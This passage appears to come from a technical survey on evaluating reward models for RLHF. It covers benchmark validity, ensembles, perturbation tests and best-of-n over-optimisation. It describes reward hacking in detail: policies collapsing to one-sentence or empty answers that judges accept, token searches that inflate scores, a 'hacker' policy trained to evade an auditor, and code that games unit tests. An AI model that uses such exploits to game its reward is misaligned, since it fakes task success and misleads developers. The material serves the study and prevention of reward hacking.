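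These figures give a correlation between benchmark score and PPO result of about 0.72 across all 17, but about −0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. The benchmark identified those three, but among the nine matched reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to almost no difference in the trained policy.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also did best at best-of-16, yet PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct were trained differently from the same Llama base model, so a reward model and a policy can be mismatched even when they are fairly closely related. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They also found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models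 do, although this doesn't establish why PPO went badly. They advise developers to train their own base model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe rather than download that reward model.

Task averages alone cannot distinguish reward hacking from a reward signal too weak to move the policy. Malik and colleagues also report the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be reported at its peak score. The PPO results are therefore better evidence of how much a reward model can help than of when over-optimisation begins.

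### Which offline measures predict the result of training

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests which low-compute measurements predict the outcome of training. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. It also includes 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses of known correctness.

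They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and another drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected response. Training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to such pairs without generating new responses during training. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

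The trained models' Arena scores, which work like chess ratings, ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine reward models produced a model that scored slightly lower than the untrained one, though within the margin of error. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family led to a score of 1204, while training with the 20-billion-parameter version led to 1173.

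Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. The accuracy of a reward model's overall ranking of 20 known language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on the original 2024 RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that scored well on it, and correlations within such a narrow range are unreliable.

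The evidence from nine reward models is inconclusive. With so few models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of a dozen metrics will look good partly by luck. The preference test, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website, which gives that test an advantage over the others. More importantly for online reinforcement learning, the policy never searches for new high-scoring responses during DPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that online algorithms may have different requirements.

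Later experiments with online training found weaker relationships. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the results.

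Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts the outcome poorly because it counts every misranking as equally harmful. Suppose the policy's average proxy reward on a prompt is 1.0, and the reward model gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.6. This counts as an error, but both responses are below average, so training will generally make both less likely. If the rejected response scored 1.6, training would reinforce it. Their "harm-aware" accuracy doesn't count a misranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlations were also below 0.4.

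They also prove that some errors help. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, an accurate reward can keep the policy at the mediocre response for a long time, and underrating that response speeds up learning. They further prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses barely affect training. However, the threshold for "sufficiently rare" falls exponentially as training gets longer, so this doesn't guarantee that the one-in-10,000 stock phrase is safe in a long run.

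The clearest case of a benchmark missing reward hacking is in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward models scored 87.9 and 88.5 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

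Generative reward models write out their reasons, so Lai and colleagues checked whether the reasons behind correct verdicts were sound. A judge might pick the better answer, a sympathetic one, only because it has bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points to any answer. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct verdicts with sound reasons clearly separates the two models, with RRM-32B at 56.0% and Qwen3-14B at 70.2%.

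Across the reward models Lai and colleagues used to train policies, this stricter score correlated above 0.9 with the policy's final performance on all three benchmarks, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. The stricter score is promising but less proven than those correlations suggest. There were only a handful of reward models, so one collapsed policy can inflate the correlation, and two of the models had been trained to do well on this kind of check. Gemini-3-Pro also both supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

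The 2026 experiments give little reason to expect a correlation near 0.77 in online training, though they do not refute Frick and colleagues' result, because none of them repeats the DPO setup. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, found that the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results.

### Disagreement as a warning

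A developer can measure disagreement between reward models without gold labels by training several on the same comparisons with different random seeds and scoring the same responses with each. Training on the same data makes the models give similar scores to responses like those in the data, but it puts little constraint on their scores for unusual responses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) showed that optimising a policy against one reward model may not improve its score under another trained on the same data.

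An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, most simply by averaging them. More cautious methods take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested all three. Under best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, while the plain average over-optimised when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it entirely only when combined with a small KL penalty.

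Members of an ensemble can also agree on a mistake. Suppose three reward models give the plain egg answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the padded one 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. All three overrate the padding, but they disagree no more about it than about the plain answer. If they gave an answer ending in stray symbols 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0, the disagreement would be obvious. In general, the error of member i is

$$e_i = b + d_i$$

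where b is common to all members and d_i is specific to one. The spread between members depends only on the d_i. Averaging tends to cancel the d_i and leaves b untouched, so a policy optimised against the average can still exploit b.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors cost. If m members each estimate a true difference of 1 with error variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation η, the ensemble picks the better response with probability

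$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1, a single member is right 84% of the time and five independent members are right 99% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, five members reach 90%, and no number of members can exceed 92%.

Ensembles of reward models work better when their members differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained models beat those whose members differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles allowed several kinds of reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

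Reward models from different developers may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a question wrong on HELM, a collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, but many reward models start from the same kinds of network. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how errors correlate on responses that the optimised policy can reach, which requires gold labels. Shared errors also affect experiments that use a second reward model as the gold reward, because a policy that exploits an error in both models would appear to have improved.

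Much of the newer work measures disagreement with less computation or turns it into a penalty. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one large network and differ only in their final layers or in small trainable add-ons. These save memory, but errors in the shared network may affect every member. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses disagreement between members to decide how far to trust a reward, but its tests were in grid worlds and continuous control, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

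Better estimates of uncertainty may not produce better policies. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward-learning methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences but led to similar policies across 12 control tasks. The probabilities a single reward model assigns are also a measure of its uncertainty, but *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that their accuracy correlates only imperfectly with the model's RewardBench 2 score.

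### What a pass and a fail justify

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model before doing further work on it. A low score in one domain is a reason to look at the misranked responses, especially if the planned training prompts come from that domain. A high score justifies testing the reward model on the policy's own responses, but not starting a full training run. If two reward models both score reasonably well, the evidence from PPO favors the one built on the policy's own model family over the one that scores a few points higher.

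High disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is a good reason to collect gold labels, but the average score may still be right because the models' errors can cancel. Low disagreement doesn't show that the average is right, because models that share a bias can also agree. A developer who can collect 200 gold labels should therefore use some of them on responses that every model scores highly.

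## Perturbation tests and adversarial search

A benchmark tests a reward model on whatever responses its makers collected. A perturbation test takes one response y, changes a single thing about it to get y′, and compares the two scores:

$$\Delta R = r(x, y') - r(x, y)$$

In a perturbation test, nobody has to judge which version of a response is better, because the type of edit determines how the reward model's score should change. An edit that keeps the meaning should not change the score, and one that breaks the reasoning should lower it.

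Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, give examples of edits that should leave the score nearly unchanged and edits that should lower it. One solution includes the step 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. Rewording "compute the sum" as "add the numbers together" doesn't affect the mathematics, so ΔR should be close to zero. In another problem, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back five times a week, for a total of 30 miles. The edit changes the question to 8 miles each way, seven times a week, but leaves the solution as it was. The right answer is now 112 miles, so the score should drop.

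Both predictions assume that the edit changed only what the tester intended, but a language model that rewords a proof can accidentally repair or break it. Edits that break the reasoning are most informative on responses with high scores, because a score that starts at 0.1 cannot fall far.

### Static edits to mathematical solutions

Tiwari and colleagues tested three open process reward models for mathematics. Two are Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the reward. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B below), looks for the first wrong step, and its lowest step score is the reward.

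The static test used GPT-4o to produce thousands of edited solutions and check that each edit had worked, followed by manual inspection of the pairs with the largest score changes. Rewording a solution, or making it wordier or terser, changed nearly all scores from Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B by less than 0.1. Edits that broke the reasoning had mixed effects. Changing the numbers in the question lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen-7B but only 0.45 for Skywork-7B. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen-7B and 0.15 for Skywork-7B.

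Even the larger average drops leave room for exploitation. Qwen-7B's score drops for the unfounded assumption clustered around 1 and 0. If every drop were exactly 1 or 0, an average of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their full reward, and a policy could learn to produce more like those.

The published results are partly inconsistent. The main text reports that Skywork-7B heavily penalises solutions paired with an unrelated question, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen-7B hardly reacts. The average changes in the appendix reverse this order, at −0.20 for Skywork-7B and −0.32 for Qwen-7B. The appendix also describes Qwen-7B as missing unfounded assumptions, despite the average drop of 0.78. It is therefore safer to conclude that both models miss some corrupted reasoning than to say which model misses which kind.

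### Gradient search and GRPO on the same reward models

Unlike those edits, the additions in the second test were chosen to raise the score. Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions to eight problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and used the gradient of the reward model's score to choose up to 100 tokens to add to each. The same tokens had to work on all eight solutions. In the third test, they trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, using GRPO with the process reward model's score as the only reward.

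| Process reward model | Flawed solutions, before search | With 100 added tokens | Proxy reward under GRPO | Accuracy under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | above 0.8 | peak of 3–4% |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | no run | no run |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

The search succeeded completely against Skywork-1.5B. The tokens it found were mostly formatting marks and connectives such as "therefore". They also raised the average score of eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions that were not used in the search from 0.305 to 0.924. Skywork-7B's score barely changed, and Qwen-7B's fell.

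A developer with only the search results would probably have picked Qwen-7B as the safest of the three, but it failed fastest in training. The policy learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, which announced a step-by-step solution. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step, and its lowest step score is a perfect 1.0.

The search could not have found this exploit because it could add tokens to a flawed solution but not delete any, so the wrong step remained and kept the minimum score low. The policy, however, could omit the solution entirely. Resistance to a search is evidence only about the responses that the search can construct, and a gradient method may miss good candidates even among those. A static test that scored a nearly empty solution would have exposed the flaw with almost no extra work, but none of the eight types of edit removed the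 solution.

These were small experiments. The search used eight solutions and one random seed, and Qwen-7B's average starting score was 0.658 on the 2024 solutions but 0.287 on the 2025 ones, so a different eight could have given quite different results. Only Qwen-7B went through all three tests, because Skywork-7B had no training run and Skywork-1.5B had no static edits. AIME is also far too hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy's accuracy stayed near zero, so it had little room to fall, and even a perfect reward would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. The runs show that the proxy reward can approach its maximum without any real gain in accuracy, though a more capable policy might have improved for a while first.

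### Rewording the trained policy's answers

Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the answers of the policy trained on Skywork-1.5B to test what it had learned. If its reward came from better reasoning, the same reasoning in different words should score as high. On AIME 2025 problems, the starting policy's answers scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style.

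The other 57% may not come from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. Some of it may be reward for content that only resembles a solution. The calculation also lacks a control. Rewording the starting policy's answers would show how much reward answers lose from rewording alone.

The same kind of rewording lowered Skywork-7B's average score by only 0.02 in the static test. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference, but training may also have moved the policy towards phrasing that has an unusually strong effect on the score. A developer should therefore repeat perturbation tests on responses that have already gone through some selection or training, because a reward model that passes on ordinary text may still fail on these responses.

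### Judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a collapse to opening sentences during training. The generative reward model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the policy's response and a correct reference answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens, mostly stock openings with no solution after them, and the reward model kept accepting them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the weakness as particularly dangerous in this kind of training because the policy can discover it without an outside attacker.

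Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content, some just a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one phrase on one question set |
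|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last column matters most for training, because a policy can settle on whichever phrase works best. Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed this problem. Qwen2.5-72B had higher agreement than Qwen2.5-7B, yet it accepted empty answers five times as often. Within the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance did not rise steadily with size. It was lowest in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which hardly agreed with people at all, then rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

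Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, worked better on mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see those questions.

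Retraining was the most effective repair. An existing judge, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labelled responses, accepted only 1.1% of empty answers on average, although its highest rate was 11.5%. To train Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to this data, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. Its agreement with people was almost the same as the earlier judge's. The judges in these tests date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but scoring a few hundred empty answers takes so little compute that it can be done for every judge.

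### Known biases in recent reward models

Reward models for general conversation fail in less obvious ways. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to answers and scored them with five reward models, four of which ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

In some newer reward models, length bias has reversed. One test used school mathematics problems to compare a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. The oldest reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer. A test that checks only for a preference for long answers would miss this bias against them.

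All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to the same wrong answers with a note of doubt. Adding such a note to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of these cases.

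Some of these biases were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that encodes padding. They then removed that component before computing the score. When the corrected models selected from 64 answers per question on GSM8K, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed on sycophancy because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as those who were wrong.

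*reWordBench* (2025) reports less reassuring results on rewording than Tiwari and colleagues do. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark as a set of 28 transformations, some imitating ordinary noise in text and others aimed at code, mathematics or safety prompts. Minor edits that should preserve the ranking substantially lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Random errors alone would lower accuracy only to chance, so in those cases the edits must have systematically led the models to score the worse response higher.

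The two results are compatible because they concern different reward models and use different measures. A score shift of 0.05 counts as stable under ΔR, but it can reverse the ranking of two responses whose scores differ by 0.03. Best-of-n and GRPO both depend on such comparisons, so a developer should check whether an edit changes the ranking as well as how far it moves the score. *reWordBench* also reports that training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust to other kinds of edit.

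### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Most perturbation tests start from a list of suspected biases, so they may miss others that a policy finds. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, covers length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to read sampled responses with their scores and suggest attributes that might explain the high scores. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The procedure keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats.

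The search was run on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. Seventeen candidates reached a final test on new prompts, and 10 met both conditions with statistical significance. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search started with typing errors, which lowered the score, then moved to repeated words and from there to extra spaces, which raised it.

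A more worrying bias appeared in questions about events that never happened. One candidate bias was a made-up quotation from a named official, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested invented details in general. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred responses containing them only 16% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a predicted preference of 93%.

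The results depend on the judge as well as the reward model. One of the 10 biases is advising a person distressed by a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. The search also depends on the sampled responses. In a test with artificially planted biases, it was most likely to suggest the right attribute when a moderate share of the samples had it, so it would probably miss something like the one-in-10,000 stock phrase. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that the search also found some biases that a policy may never learn, because text with triple spaces, for instance, is very unlikely under the reference policy.

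Later methods also use the search to repair the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposed six possible exploits of RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, from only 50 scored pairs of responses. Fine-tuning on examples built to counter such exploits improved three reward models' results on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports that a reward model can guide the search for its own failures without a prepared list of attributes.

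### Training a policy to find exploits

Adversarial search can also use a trained policy. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against a frozen reward model. The "hacker" is a policy trained with PPO to score highly and escape detection. The "auditor" is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

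Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses really are good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose examples of exploits for the auditor. They calculate

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where G is how far the hacker's response outscores the preferred response in the dataset, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in the reward model's activations. It is 1 if moving from the rejected response to the hacker's response goes the same way as moving to the preferred one, and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, so that G = 2. With C = 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the response may simply be very good. With C = 0.1, S is 1.8, and it becomes a likely example of an exploit.

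Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The average proxy reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the genuine responses an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The comparison favours the auditor, which had trained for this task. Its genuine training examples also came from the preference dataset and its exploits from the hacker, so it may partly have learned to recognise where a response came from.

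Its accuracy is unclear because the reported figures cannot all come from the same test. On average, a genuine response outranked an exploit 82% of the time (an AUC of 0.82). But the reported false positive rates of 4.4% to 6.8% and false negative rates of 5.2% to 8.6% would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 in each of the three settings.

The auditor was still useful in training. Beigi and colleagues scaled down the proxy reward of suspicious responses and trained new policies with PPO. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row concerns code that games unit tests, so it is relevant to learned rewards only by analogy.

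| Measure | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | PPO with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of unit tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses removed much of the problem even without the auditor, which suggests that the hacker had found exploits that ordinary PPO would also find. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit did not always detect another. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and unit-test gaming, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues warn that the method may miss exploits that match the annotators' own preferences, such as padding when annotators favour long answers.

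The procedure needs access to the reward model's activations and took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. Because the hacker is trained with online reinforcement learning, a developer cannot run this test on stored responses. A developer who only wants to know whether exploits exist could stop after training the hacker and collect gold rewards for its highest-scoring responses.

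## Best-of-n and rejection sampling as a trial of the reward model

Training a policy to find exploits in the reward model requires online reinforcement learning, which developers hope to postpone. Best-of-n selection optimizes against the reward model without any training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling adds only fine-tuning on the selected responses. Either method can test the reward model if the developer checks whether the selected responses also improve on a gold measure.

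### Running the trial

The developer first samples K responses to each of several hundred prompts, using the temperature and length limit planned for training, and scores them all with the reward model.

The next step is to compute the expected winner at each n. Drawing fresh samples for every n would be wasteful, because a single pool already contains many possible groups of n. Sort the responses to one prompt by proxy reward, lowest first, and let g₍ⱼ₎ be the gold reward of the j-th. That response wins a group of n if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 responses below it. Averaging over all possible groups gives the formula that Gui and colleagues use:

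$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\, g_{(j)}$$

Tied responses again take the average of their block, and putting proxy rewards in place of gold rewards gives the proxy curve.

Suppose a pool holds five answers that, in order of rising proxy reward, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The expected gold reward is 0.4 at n = 1, 0.5 at n = 2, 0.4 at n = 3, 0.2 at n = 4 and 0 at n = 5. As n rises, best-of-n selects the top-scoring wrong answer from a growing share of the possible groups of n answers, and at n = 5 it selects that answer from the only possible group. A real trial averages such curves over all the prompts.

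Gold labels are usually the main cost. If a program can check the answers, the developer can label the whole pool. If people must judge them, the developer can save labels when n is large, because the winner of a large group almost always comes from the top of the ranking. At n = 64 in a pool of 256, the winner is one of the ten highest-scoring responses 95% of the time, so labelling those ten and a few random ones per prompt is nearly enough. At n = 4 the winner is among those ten only 15% of the time, and it is cheaper to draw a few groups of four and label their winners. In both cases, the judges should see winners and random responses mixed together, without their scores.

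The developer then plots both curves against n. The proxy curve rises for any reward model, even one that assigns random numbers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the winner outscores a fresh response from the same policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% at n = 4 and 98% at n = 64. Even a reward model whose scores are unrelated to quality can reach this limit, so the developer has to use the gold curve to judge whether the reward model tracks quality.

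A noisy gold curve will often peak somewhere in the middle by chance. With 500 prompts and answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of each point can be about 2 percentage points. Gui and colleagues therefore report a downturn only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the end of the curve is entirely above zero, using an interval that accounts for choosing the peak after seeing the data.

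### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes no weights, but the winners follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary responses, and the KL divergence between the two has a simple formula. The winner's quantile in the proxy ranking has density nu^(n−1), against a density of 1 for an ordinary response. The average logarithm of that ratio, over winners, is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

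The result doesn't depend on the reward model, so a developer can compare several reward models at the same n and nominal divergence.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound for a model with a finite set of possible responses, although papers quoted it as an equality for years. It is exact if the policy never produces the same response twice and no two responses tie. Otherwise, the bound can be very loose. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, and the reward model prefers one of them. Even if selection produces that answer every time, the resulting policy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, however large n is.

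| Samples n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | True divergence with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 0.69 nats |

If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if δ is one in a million, but if δ is one in a thousand, the bound is about 8 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The formula is therefore safe for essays and long solutions, but not for one-word answers or for a policy sampled at such a low temperature that it keeps producing the same response. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on ε, the probability of the selected response under the starting policy. It stays close to the usual formula when nε is small and levels off near ln(1/ε) when nε is large.

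### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring a gold curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

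In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average reward set to zero, two curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α describes how much gold reward the early optimisation gains and β how quickly the gains disappear, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. The curve returns to zero only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A best-of-n trial can therefore show the start of a decline, but rarely all of it.

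Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Their reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so they don't trust it for the very start of training.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards and over-optimised less. α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, except that α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether the loss came from more data or a bigger network. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward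 peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL very differently, and this is the most important result for anyone who wants to use best-of-n as a rehearsal. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to reach its peak and to over-optimise, so a best-of-n peak at 4 nats doesn't imply that a PPO run should stop at 4 nats.

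Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it eventually peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer who finds that gold reward starts to fall at a proxy reward of 1.5 under best-of-n therefore knows roughly where to start looking for problems in training. The estimate is rough because Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy reward itself.

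They also point out that their design understates the problem. The proxies learned from noiseless labels produced by a model of the same family, and the experiment does not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work has found the same rise and fall of the gold reward in other settings, including the drops in accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replicated the experiment on a smaller scale, with 1,000 prompts, small Gemma models as policies and n from 1 to 405 (0 to 5 nats). Of the three reward models compared, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses received the lowest gold scores, which shows why the gold curve is needed to choose between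 reward models. The gold scores again came from a reward model, so the replication shares this weakness with the original design.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each response, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gold reward can rise by at most

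$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K in this bound reflects how far the policy may move. The other term reflects the limits of the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. The best possible choice is therefore the best of the relevant responses that were compared.

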